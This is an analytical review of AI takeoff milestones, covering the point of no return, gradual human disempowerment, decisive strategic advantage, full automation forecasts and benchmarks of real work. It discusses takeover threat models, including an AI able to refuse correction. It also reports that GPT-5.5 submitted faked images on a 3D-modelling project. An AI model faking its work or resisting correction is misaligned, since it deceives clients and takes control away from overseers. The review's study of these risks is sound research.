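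*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) treats a nearly identical progression as a danger. People hand more decisions to AI as it gets smarter, until deciding for themselves only brings worse results. Institutions that now prefer fast machine decisions then resist human ones, and people must either accept worse results or do as they are told.

Leaders of rival companies rejected the idea of a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with one, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, had already given a lecture at Harvard about a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball thought that people in the industry shared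 this view because the outcome seemed inevitable to them, whether or not they thought it was good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes meeting someone like this at a large AI lab, who did not want an AI to rule humanity but saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and preferred it to everyone dying. These accounts rest on unnamed insiders and one conversation, so they show that some people in the industry hold this view but not how many.

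Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). Axios stood by its story. Amodei opposes letting AI govern society, but he thinks that letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, will often save lives. He also complained that rivals repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

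Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car or a single drug, but a government consists largely of tasks, and an AI that did enough of them would in effect be governing, even if nobody had decided that it should. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

A better test is whether people could take the decisions back. The passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination and can sell the car, and a parliament can ban all such cars. A country that let AI run its hospitals would keep its leverage over them as long as it could replace the AI. It would lose that leverage if the last doctors able to do the work retired and nobody had trained new ones.

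Some people would accept a permanent handover to a sufficiently benevolent AI. People would then have almost no leverage over the outcome, but the chance of a good outcome might be very high if "good" means long, safe and comfortable lives. If a good outcome also requires people to govern themselves, the handover itself would be the disaster. Amodei takes the second view, saying that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Measuring leverage can't settle this disagreement, because the two sides define a good outcome differently.

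### The objection that influence drains away

Looking for a date for the point of no return may be a mistake. One critic of Kokotajlo's essay argued that an AI takeover would be a physical event that a historian could date, whereas the point of no return depends on endless assumptions about what people might have done instead. On this view, people have been losing influence over the outcome for a long time. They lost some when OpenAI was founded, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set aside all his other work to focus on alignment.

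Kokotajlo concedes much of this at the end of his essay, where he allows that people might lose control gradually over several years, and that the loss might have begun years ago and still be going on. He later explained that he measures the loss against the influence people have now, so the point of no return comes when most of that influence is gone, however much they had in the past.

That keeps the date in the future, but it also makes the date move. Suppose someone in the illustration sets the cut-off at a quarter of present leverage. On 1 January of year 1, the cut-off is 10 points, which puts the point of no return in September of year 2. Someone who does the same a year later gets a cut-off of 5 points, which puts the point of no return four months after the first date.

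A single date is more misleading the more slowly leverage falls. If leverage drops from 40 points to 5 within a month, as it might in Kokotajlo's first example, every cut-off in between gives almost the same date. If the same drop takes thirty years at a steady rate, the dates for 30 points and 10 points are about 17 years apart, and a forecaster would do better to describe the whole decline.

### How institutions could stop needing people

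*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how a long decline of this kind could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI that plots to gain power.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The rest is that these systems run on human work, so they have to keep people alive, educated and fairly cooperative whatever their leaders intend. The researchers think the importance of this dependence is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the dependence ends, and people's deliberate control weakens too, since a strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers.

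Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this need has historically pushed them to build schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Replacing them with automated forces would weaken that check, and with good enough surveillance a government could stop protests before they began.

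About 60% of American output goes to paying for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Businesses produce what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI replaces workers, more spending may go towards the needs of AI operations, such as building more data centres. Companies that insist on human oversight also lose ground to competitors. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a hypothetical corporate board that still has the legal power to overrule its AI, but sees the share price plunge when it does so because the AI had the better strategy.

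In the past, a belief that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear with that community, which helped safeguard culture against harmful beliefs. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could keep such a belief going however much it harmed people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that fixing a problem in one of the three systems often adds to the strain on another, so the systems may not keep each other in check. For example, if governments tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, people have money to spend, but they rely for it on a state that no longer needs them.

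People might live comfortably while they lose the ability to steer the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between absolute disempowerment, in which people can't meet their basic needs because AI outbids them for land and energy, and relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer as their share of influence shrinks. In the relative case, output could boom and crime could fall. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that the process reinforces itself. People keep their votes and formal authority, but each decision made without them reduces the expertise and standing they would need to contest the next one.

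Kulveit and colleagues set no date for the point of no return, and they list the location of any tipping points as a question for future research. They think people can still intervene, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions or taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. But they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Restrictions on AI would mostly be stopgaps, because the more a restriction costs, the more companies and countries gain by evading it.

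### Replies to gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay written in response, accepts that most people could lose their power in this way but doubts that everyone would. Wages would disappear, but the owners of capital would still receive income, AI could invest it for them, and governments could tax anything the AIs earned. If AI did what its users wanted, the few dozen people who head the main governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they are few enough to agree to stop. The essay puts total disempowerment with well-aligned AI at about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

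Kulveit answered that owning something on paper does not guarantee control over it. The British tax authority descends from customs collectors from around the 13th century and still gathers revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how much it collects or what the money is for. Kulveit thinks presidents and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they control them. If the US government's AIs were loyal to the government as an institution, its human leaders might come to approve whatever the AIs proposed. If the AIs were loyal to the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist.

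Another reader objected that kings did not lose their powers quietly. The English beheaded one king and overthrew another, and the British monarchy gave up the rest of its powers peacefully only after the French had beheaded their own king. That looks more like a violent AI takeover, followed by surrender elsewhere, than a gradual loss of control.

Much of the disagreement is about how fierce the competition will be. One defender of the gradual account imagined two teams of people and AIs, of which only the more powerful survives the week. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible, while Team B asks for the same on condition that its people stay in charge. The defender predicted that Team A would survive, with its people no longer in power. A sceptic asked why both teams could not survive. Team B can accept the condition if it reduces the team's power by 1% and the loser only ends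 up a little poorer, but not if it halves the team's power and the winner takes everything. Companies under a common regulator are closer to the first case, and countries at war are closer to the second.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests leaving most of the work until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and they will have powerful AI to help by then. This is reasonable if people notice the problem while they still have plenty of leverage. They would surely notice mass unemployment, but a loss of influence that came with rising incomes would be much easier to ignore. The essay itself describes a world in which AI companies sell flattering systems that play down warnings about this loss because customers prefer them, and the minority who want the truth control less than 1% of the world's wealth. It describes this scenario as more convincing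 than expected, though still unlikely.

Others ask whether the loss would be bad. In the discussion beneath Kulveit's (2025) announcement of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the EA Forum, Matthew Barnett suggested that a gradual and peaceful disempowerment of humanity could be good from an impartial point of view. Few people regret that the aristocracy lost influence in the Industrial Revolution, but the people who gained from that decline could enjoy what they gained. 80,000 Hours worries that AI systems with no conscious experience might replace humanity, in which case nobody would benefit.

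*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, answers that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. As it stands, this doesn't address Kulveit and colleagues' argument. They expect people to keep voting, but claim that votes would matter less to a government that no longer needed the voters.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a better political objection, arguing that accounts of gradual disempowerment include every feedback that makes matters worse and none that counteracts the decline. In these accounts, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people in real societies notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight. Jedlička expects that the anticipation of very advanced AI could itself cause a social upheaval, possibly before the technology arrives.

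The quarrel of November 2026 gives his view some support, because executives were already competing to be seen as defenders of human control. Resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but it can fail. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about automated policing, it becomes less likely to succeed the longer people wait. Jedlička recalls that a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, if enough people in the AI industry think that losing control is inevitable, they may not try to prevent it.

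### How it differs from a decisive strategic advantage

The point of no return can come after an actor gains a decisive strategic advantage, or without anyone gaining one.

Suppose a democracy understands and controls an AI that could disarm every other country tomorrow. It has a decisive strategic advantage, but its voters and ministers can still choose to share the technology, set up an international authority, conquer the world or do nothing, and these choices lead to very different futures. People may never have had more power to steer the outcome, though nearly all of that power is in one country, and foreigners can do little except try to persuade its leaders. If the United States had a decisive advantage in the late 1940s, it was in roughly this position when it proposed the Baruch Plan.

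In Kokotajlo's second example, which is the reverse of the first, hundreds of companies and governments depend on AI systems that none of them fully controls. No company, country or AI could defeat the rest. Every government would like to slow down, but none will do so alone, and the industry is rich enough to block an agreement. An analyst who watched only for a dominant actor would mistake this for healthy competition. Kulveit and colleagues present their own scenario as an alternative to those in which an AI seizes a decisive strategic advantage.

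The point of no return coincides with decisive strategic advantage when an AI that nobody can correct becomes able to overpower everyone. The outcome then depends on the motives the AI already has. Alexander puts the chance that it would want to destroy humanity at 20%. If people could still inspect and retrain such an AI, a reliable way of correcting its motives could therefore lower the risk by up to 20 percentage points. Once the AI could refuse correction, the same method would give people no influence over the outcome, even if the AI turned out to be harmless.

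## Full automation of cognitive labour

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence because AI will do their work better and more cheaply. Full automation of cognitive labour is the point at which AI could do all mental work as well and as cheaply as people. This endpoint doesn't require a dominant actor, and judging whether it has been reached doesn't require working out what people might have done instead. But writers use "full automation" for at least four states of the world, which could arrive decades apart.

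### Could do, could do cheaply, has done

The least demanding meaning of full automation is that AI has the skill to do every cognitive task. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of his 2023 study, Davidson counts as cognitive any part of a job that somebody could do remotely or that happens in the brain. That includes nearly all office work and much of a plumber's job, such as looking at and listening to the pipes, choosing a plan and deciding what to do with each hand from moment to moment.

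A stricter definition also requires AI to be affordable and available in sufficient quantity. If people write a billion emails a day, AI can take over email only when there are enough chips to write a billion equally good ones a day. Davidson therefore separates the tasks AI can *perform* from those it can *automate*. He expected AI to be able to automate tasks soon after it could perform them, because computing was already cheap. In 2023 a rented chip cost about $1 an hour, and ten of them matched a standard estimate of the brain's computing power, so a machine equivalent of a person would cost about $10 an hour. He noted that this might be too optimistic, because demand for chips could push up their price and the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run.

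"Full automation" can also mean that AI has actually replaced people, which depends on managers, customers and regulators as well as on AI's capabilities. Davidson distinguishes between the takeoff of AI's capabilities and the takeoff of its impact, and thinks either could be faster. Regulations might keep capable AI out of the economy and then loosen over decades. In an extreme case, they might keep it out until an AI seized power, and AI's whole impact would then come at once.

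The most demanding definition of full automation includes physical work. Cotra's self-sufficient AI population would need robots to mine quartz, etch chips and build power stations. In Planned Obsolescence, she says AI will more likely than not reach this milestone within ten years. She also thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world while still depending on people for some physical tasks, so anyone worried about a takeover can't safely wait for this stage.

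Full automation of cognitive labour, as used here, falls between a capability, such as skill at a task, and a consequence, such as the replacement of workers. Physical automation can be either, depending on whether robots could do the work or already do it. Nobody has to lose a job for AI to reach full automation of cognitive labour, but testing one model can't establish that AI has reached it, because it also depends on wages and the number of chips. An AI that does an accountant's work for $10 an hour is cheaper than an accountant who earns $40 an hour but more expensive than one who earns $5, so the same software could automate accounting in one country and not in another.

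### Davidson's path from 20% to 100%

This endpoint's main technical use is in Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, which estimates how long AI would take to go from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them.

He weighted each task by what people earned while doing it in 2020. If somebody paid $50 an hour spends two hours on invoices, that adds $100 to the weight of invoicing. People earn roughly half of the world's annual output of about $100 trillion, so automating 20% of their work would be worth about $10 trillion a year. He admitted that 20% was a fairly arbitrary starting point. A single success such as self-driving cars could be enough to reach a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

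An AI can "readily" do a task only if organisations would need no more than a year to adapt, so it can't readily handle an insurer's claims if the insurer would first have to spend five years rebuilding its records.

Davidson measured the distance from 20% to 100% in effective compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

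His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, but the evidence was thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough, which would mean a factor of about 90,000. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested a factor of only about 100. He considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

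Rising investment would increase effective compute about threefold a year, so a 10,000-fold increase would take about eight years. AI shortens this by doing some of the research. If AI automates half of the tasks in designing algorithms and chips, the researchers can all move to the other half and get at least twice as much done. Better algorithms and chips then allow the next AI to automate more tasks, which speeds up research further. Davidson assumed that AI research would be somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI might already be doing 40% of AI research by the time it could do 20% of all cognitive work.

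| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Human investment alone, simple version | 8 |
| Human investment alone, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| With AI doing part of the research | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions | 3 |

His own median was also three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years. He thought AI at the endpoint could very likely disempower humanity permanently if that were its goal, and that superintelligence would probably follow within a year.

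The simulations leave out delays in deploying AI and in moving people to new work. They also treat research as a set of tasks that AI takes over one by one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that real researchers must choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish, and that benchmarks capture little of this. It still says AI is fairly likely to match the best human researchers within years.

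Davidson's simulations, now mainly of historical interest, gave a median date of 2043 for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks, or 2033 if training such an AI took much less computing than he expected. Forecasters have since changed their dates a great deal. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord notes that the average forecast of the time until AGI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 over a five-year period. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI and one of the more sceptical forecasters, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, with an 80% range from 2027 to beyond 2050.

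Kokotajlo had moved his dates later since 2023, while Erdil had moved his earlier. By November 2026 expectations had shifted again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites an update from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could begin well before AI can do every job outside AI research.

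Davidson's three-year estimate for the takeoff is harder to check than his dates. The three years start when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive work. He judged in 2023 that the figure was less than 1%, and there is no agreed figure for today, so it is unclear whether the three years have begun.

### Why the last few percent matter

Suppose an economy has 100 cognitive tasks and 100 workers, one on each. Each unit of output needs a fixed amount of every task, as a car needs four wheels and one engine. If AI does 90 of the tasks at no cost, the 100 workers can move to the remaining ten. Each of those tasks then has ten workers instead of one, and output rises tenfold. More AI can't raise output further, because the human tasks limit it. If AI does 99 tasks, all 100 workers move to the last one and the limit is a hundredfold.

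If AI automates a share *x* of the tasks, the limit is 1/(1 − *x*). Automating 90% of the tasks raises the limit tenfold, and going from 90% to 99% raises it tenfold again. At 100%, human labour no longer sets a limit.

The limit is lower if only some people can do the remaining work. Suppose the last 1% is judging whether bridge designs are safe, and only a tenth of the workforce could learn to do it. Then ten workers can do this work instead of 100, and the limit at 99% automation falls from a hundredfold to tenfold.

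The obvious objection is that an economy is not a car. A law firm whose AI can't appear in court could use it to draft contracts so clear that fewer disputes reach a judge. When one task is scarce, people find ways to do with less of it. Davidson included this by letting plentiful AI work make up for some of the missing human work. The limit on output then becomes

(1/(1 − *x*))^(1 − 1/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that describes how easily tasks replace one another. If ρ is hugely negative, the exponent is close to 1, which gives the fixed-proportions limit. Davidson's best guess was −0.5, which makes the exponent 3.

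| Share of tasks automated | Limit with fixed proportions | Limit with Davidson's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

The result depends heavily on ρ. When ρ is −0.1, the exponent is 11, and automating only half of the tasks would raise the limit to about 2,000 times present output. If tasks were even easier to replace, with ρ at zero or above, there would be no limit. Davidson called his evidence on ρ only weakly relevant. An economic explosion can be expected long before full automation if tasks replace one another easily, but most of the growth would come at the very end if they hardly do.

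The larger numbers in the table also assume unlimited AI and ignore machines and buildings, which cognitive labour cannot replace. Davidson's full model includes them. His "wild guess" was that unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would raise output only about sixfold if nobody built more machines or buildings. The full report gives about fourfold. If either estimate is right, a shortage of machines and buildings would stop growth before the tenfold limit at 90% automation did. Automating the last few percent of tasks would matter more in research on computer hardware, where he put the corresponding figure at about a hundredfold.

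The last few tasks also matter for wages. In an economy of 100 tasks where the AI's work is free, the people doing the remaining tasks earn all the income from labour, even if only one task remains. Once AI can do that task too, nobody has to pay a person more than the AI would cost. Workers could therefore be doing very well when AI can do 99 of the tasks, and lose nearly all their bargaining power when it can do the last one.

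### Why one survey gave both 2047 and 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey's two ways of asking about full automation produced answers 69 years apart.

Some researchers gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", defined as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore jobs such as jury service in which being human is an advantage in itself.

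| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who answered | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

The gap between the forecast dates for automating every task and automating every occupation appears in more than one survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey in the series, put full automation of labour 122 years away, far later than its date for machines that could do every task. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly, and the two dates should therefore be close.

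Differences between the questions could explain the gap in several ways. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job likely to be among the last to go. People who have just thought about surgeons may give a later date than people who have thought about tasks in general. Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may picture physical work when they think of an occupation but not when they think of a task, or may have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to.

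Physical work probably isn't the main reason. The jobs respondents most often named as the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, while healthcare had 56. People who thought the main obstacle was robots' lack of dexterity would be unlikely to have named programmers and mathematicians most often. Respondents may have found it easier to imagine a machine doing any given task than doing the whole of a job they knew well.

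Small changes in the form of the question also had large effects. When respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, their answers averaged 17 years away. When others gave the probability for fixed years, the equivalent figure was 34 years. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add a third method, extrapolating from researchers' estimates of how far their own fields have come towards human level. The median was 19 years, much closer to the answer about tasks than to the one about occupations.

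Later writers have blurred the definitions further. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, describes high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is a far lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

Neither date exactly fits full automation of cognitive labour, since both questions include physical work. Both forecasts are also old. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem, but AI solved the one about fluid flow in 2026. A fourth survey took place in 2024, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the series describes its results as coming soon.

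A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked experts in April and May 2026 about mental work only. They forecast whether and when a commercially available AI would outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, while costing no more than five times as much as the people. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. If it happened, the median date was 2050. After including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the date by which it has a 50% chance of happening is somewhere in the late 2050s.

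This milestone is less demanding than full automation. It allows 10% of tasks to remain unautomated, which caps output at ten times its present level in the fixed-proportions economy, and it allows AI to cost more than the worker. The experts may also have been too cautious about the near term. They expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluator METR reported that a model had reached 3.1 hours.

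Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of volunteers, many of them early in AI careers, half of whom expected AI to be able to do every task by 2030. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked people about their own jobs. More than half of Anthropic's staff thought that by 2030 AI would be capable of at least four-fifths of what they do now, compared with only 5% of US workers. Staff at an AI company see new models early and use them more, but they also have reasons to believe in their product. Much of their work is programming, at which AI is unusually good, so both groups could be right about their own jobs.

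### How much real work AI can do

Surveys record expectations. Several groups have tried to measure the distance directly by giving AI the kind of work that people are paid for.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that tests AI on complete freelance projects. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes the design. The benchmark has 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, in 23 fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects for which they judge the AI's work acceptable.

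When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system passed 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had reached 8.3% and 16.1%. Part of the rise came from a second AI that checked each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a larger budget, up to $150 a project against $50 for the others. American export controls interrupted its evaluation after 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% if it had failed the remaining 22.

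An AI that scores 16% on whole projects may already be able to do most of the tasks within them, because a project fails if any important part of it fails. Suppose each project has 20 parts and the AI gets each one right 91% of the time, independently of the others. It will then complete only about 15% of projects. To complete 90%, it must get each part right about 99.5% of the time. A small gain in reliability could therefore raise the score sharply.

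The index also allows a rough cost estimate. The projects were worth over $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. An AI that used its full $150 budget on every project and succeeded on 16% of them would cost about $930 per acceptable result, excluding the cost of checking. That is more than a person would cost, even though each AI attempt costs only a quarter as much. The true figure is lower if the AI often stayed under its budget.

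Checking work is expensive because AI can't yet do it well. When the index's developers tried AI judges, the judges overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, reported a much higher figure for smaller tasks. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's database of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI succeeded roughly 60% of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, its success rate on most text-based tasks will be 88% to 97% by 2030. They found steady improvement across many kinds of work and little sign of sudden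 jumps in narrow areas.

However, "success" here means minimally sufficient quality, and the researchers chose tasks that language models could attempt. The forecast also implies a failure rate of 3% to 12%. A second attempt or a quick check may fix failures that occur at random, but if the same kinds of task always fail, those tasks become the bottleneck.

The result also depends on what counts as AI doing a task and how tasks are weighted. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) counts a piece of work as done by AI if a person only has to check it briefly, but not if they have to revise it substantially, and weights each piece by the time it takes. Davidson weighted tasks by pay, which could give a different percentage for the same AI if the hardest hours of work are also the best paid.

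Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its employees' work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and judged them by the standards it applies to its staff (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best score was 65% of the points, which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both achieved (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In February, one of Epoch's researchers had tried a similar experiment on his own job, and AI had failed every task.

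In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models and found that none met the standard for an employee. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, but they show the difference between doing most of a job and being able to take it over, since an employer who has to finish a third of the work still needs somebody who knows how to do it.

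Hong and colleagues give reasons why ordinary benchmarks make AI look closer to full automation than tests on real work do. Developers often design benchmarks to distinguish new models from old ones rather than to compare AI with people, the tasks tend to be easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models for the test. Taken together, the tests on real work indicate that AI is well short of full automation in 2026. Their estimates of the gap differ, but the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in under a year.

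### What has happened to jobs

Employment evidence covers people AI has already replaced, so it can lag years behind what AI could do. So far the effects look modest. *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Jeffrey Dixon, Fortune, 2026) describes a nationally representative poll of 1,250 employed US adults. Between 2023 and 2026, about 3% had lost a job because of AI, 6% had moved into a role that AI created, and 9% had received a promotion linked to AI.

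The poll covered only people in work, so it missed anybody who had lost a job to AI and not found another. It also relied on workers to know why they had lost a job, and an employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. A graduate who can't find a job because AI does the junior work has no job loss to report. The 3% is a poor guide to total displacement, but it is evidence against claims that AI has already displaced a large part of the workforce.

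*Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026) offers one explanation, which is that AI may take over many of the tasks within jobs without taking over the jobs. *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports an October 2025 to February 2026 survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. Most of the experts expected significant progress in AI but no economic transformation in the near term.

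Low unemployment is weak evidence that the endpoint is far away. In the 100-task economy, everybody still has a job when AI does 99 of the tasks, because the workers have all moved to the last one. Employment wouldn't change until AI could do that task too, so an early warning would come from changes in people's tasks and wages.

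## Why strategists prefer endpoints defined by consequences

An early warning about jobs helps a labour ministry, but it is of little use to a diplomat who wants to know how long there is to negotiate a treaty on AI. People who plan around a takeoff tend to choose an endpoint by asking which date would change their plans. Their argument for endpoints such as the point of no return and decisive strategic advantage has three premises:

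1. People forecast a takeoff in order to decide what to do, and when.
2. The most important of these decisions depend on when an action would stop working, and on who could impose an outcome on everyone else.
3. Neither test scores nor the growth of output reliably tracks either of these.

If all three hold, forecasters should try to estimate when control would be lost, or when one actor could dominate the rest, even though both are harder to observe than a test score.

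Cotra thinks people need different milestones for different purposes. She wants to judge whether AI could take over the world, and she thinks the most reliable way to describe an extreme capability is to spell out the consequences that made it worth forecasting. Two people who use phrases such as "cognitive tasks" can agree on a date while picturing very different machines. She prefers to forecast a self-sufficient AI population, partly because an AI that killed everyone before it could run its own power stations would soon lose power and shut down. She doesn't forecast a takeover directly, because it is unclear what would count as one.

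Test scores can overstate or understate an AI's real-world impact. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* gives the example of GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic job tasks that hundreds of experts helped build. Soon after the benchmark's release, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, but AI's effect on the economy stayed muted. An AI could also be dangerous despite failing a test. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* points out that an AI that can't solve a Rubik's cube can pay somebody who can. The essay proposes watching for agents that are better than the best groups of people at real-world strategic action, such as building coalitions and carrying out plans over several years. Its author admits that this milestone is as vague as others. A reader added that the best groups may use AI themselves, which would raise the bar as AI improves.

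### The case for measuring output

Growth in world output is a more serious alternative, because it is also an effect on the world. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed the test that many people now use, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year.

He expected output to track the other things that matter because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version. Somebody will therefore probably build a slightly worse AI first, and that AI would still transform the economy and be nearly as useful to an army. If he is right, an actor is unlikely to gain an overwhelming advantage while the world economy is still growing at 3% a year.

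*A slow takeoff might still look fast* treats world output as human output plus AI output, and assumes that AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. With human output set at 1, that takes the total from 2 to 4. AI produced almost nothing four years before that year began, so the total had already risen from about 1 to 2. A little growth in human output makes that a full doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow, though only just. If AI output grew tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling would come when AI went from an eighth of human output to one and a quarter times as much, with no four-year doubling before it.

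In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra similarly defines transformative AI as software with as much impact as the agricultural or industrial revolution. She quantifies that impact as economic growth ten times faster than today's. An economy that now doubles every 25 years would then double every two and a half, growing by about 32% a year.

The main advantage of such definitions is that people can check them publicly. Two people who disagree about Christiano's test can wait and see who was right. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018) turned it into a forecasting question that resolves in 2050, and in April 2025 its 221 forecasters gave a slow takeoff a 57% chance. A bet on the point of no return would be harder to settle. Cotra's definition is harder to check than Christiano's because it assumes that people use the AI everywhere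 it would be profitable, and statisticians can't measure how fast output would grow if they did.

Figures for world economic growth show no takeoff so far. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). But its forecast assumes a rise of nearly 41% in oil prices, and its economists think the AI boom is offsetting some of the damage. World output is a noisy measure of AI because many other things affect it.

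### Two sets of abilities and two delays

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, made the case that output is the wrong thing to watch. Faster growth and the loss of control would both be effects of AI's abilities, but perhaps of different abilities, and each effect would follow after its own delay:

date growth rises = date AI gains the abilities that raise growth + time to spread them through the economy

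date people lose control = date AI gains the abilities that end human control + time for them to take effect

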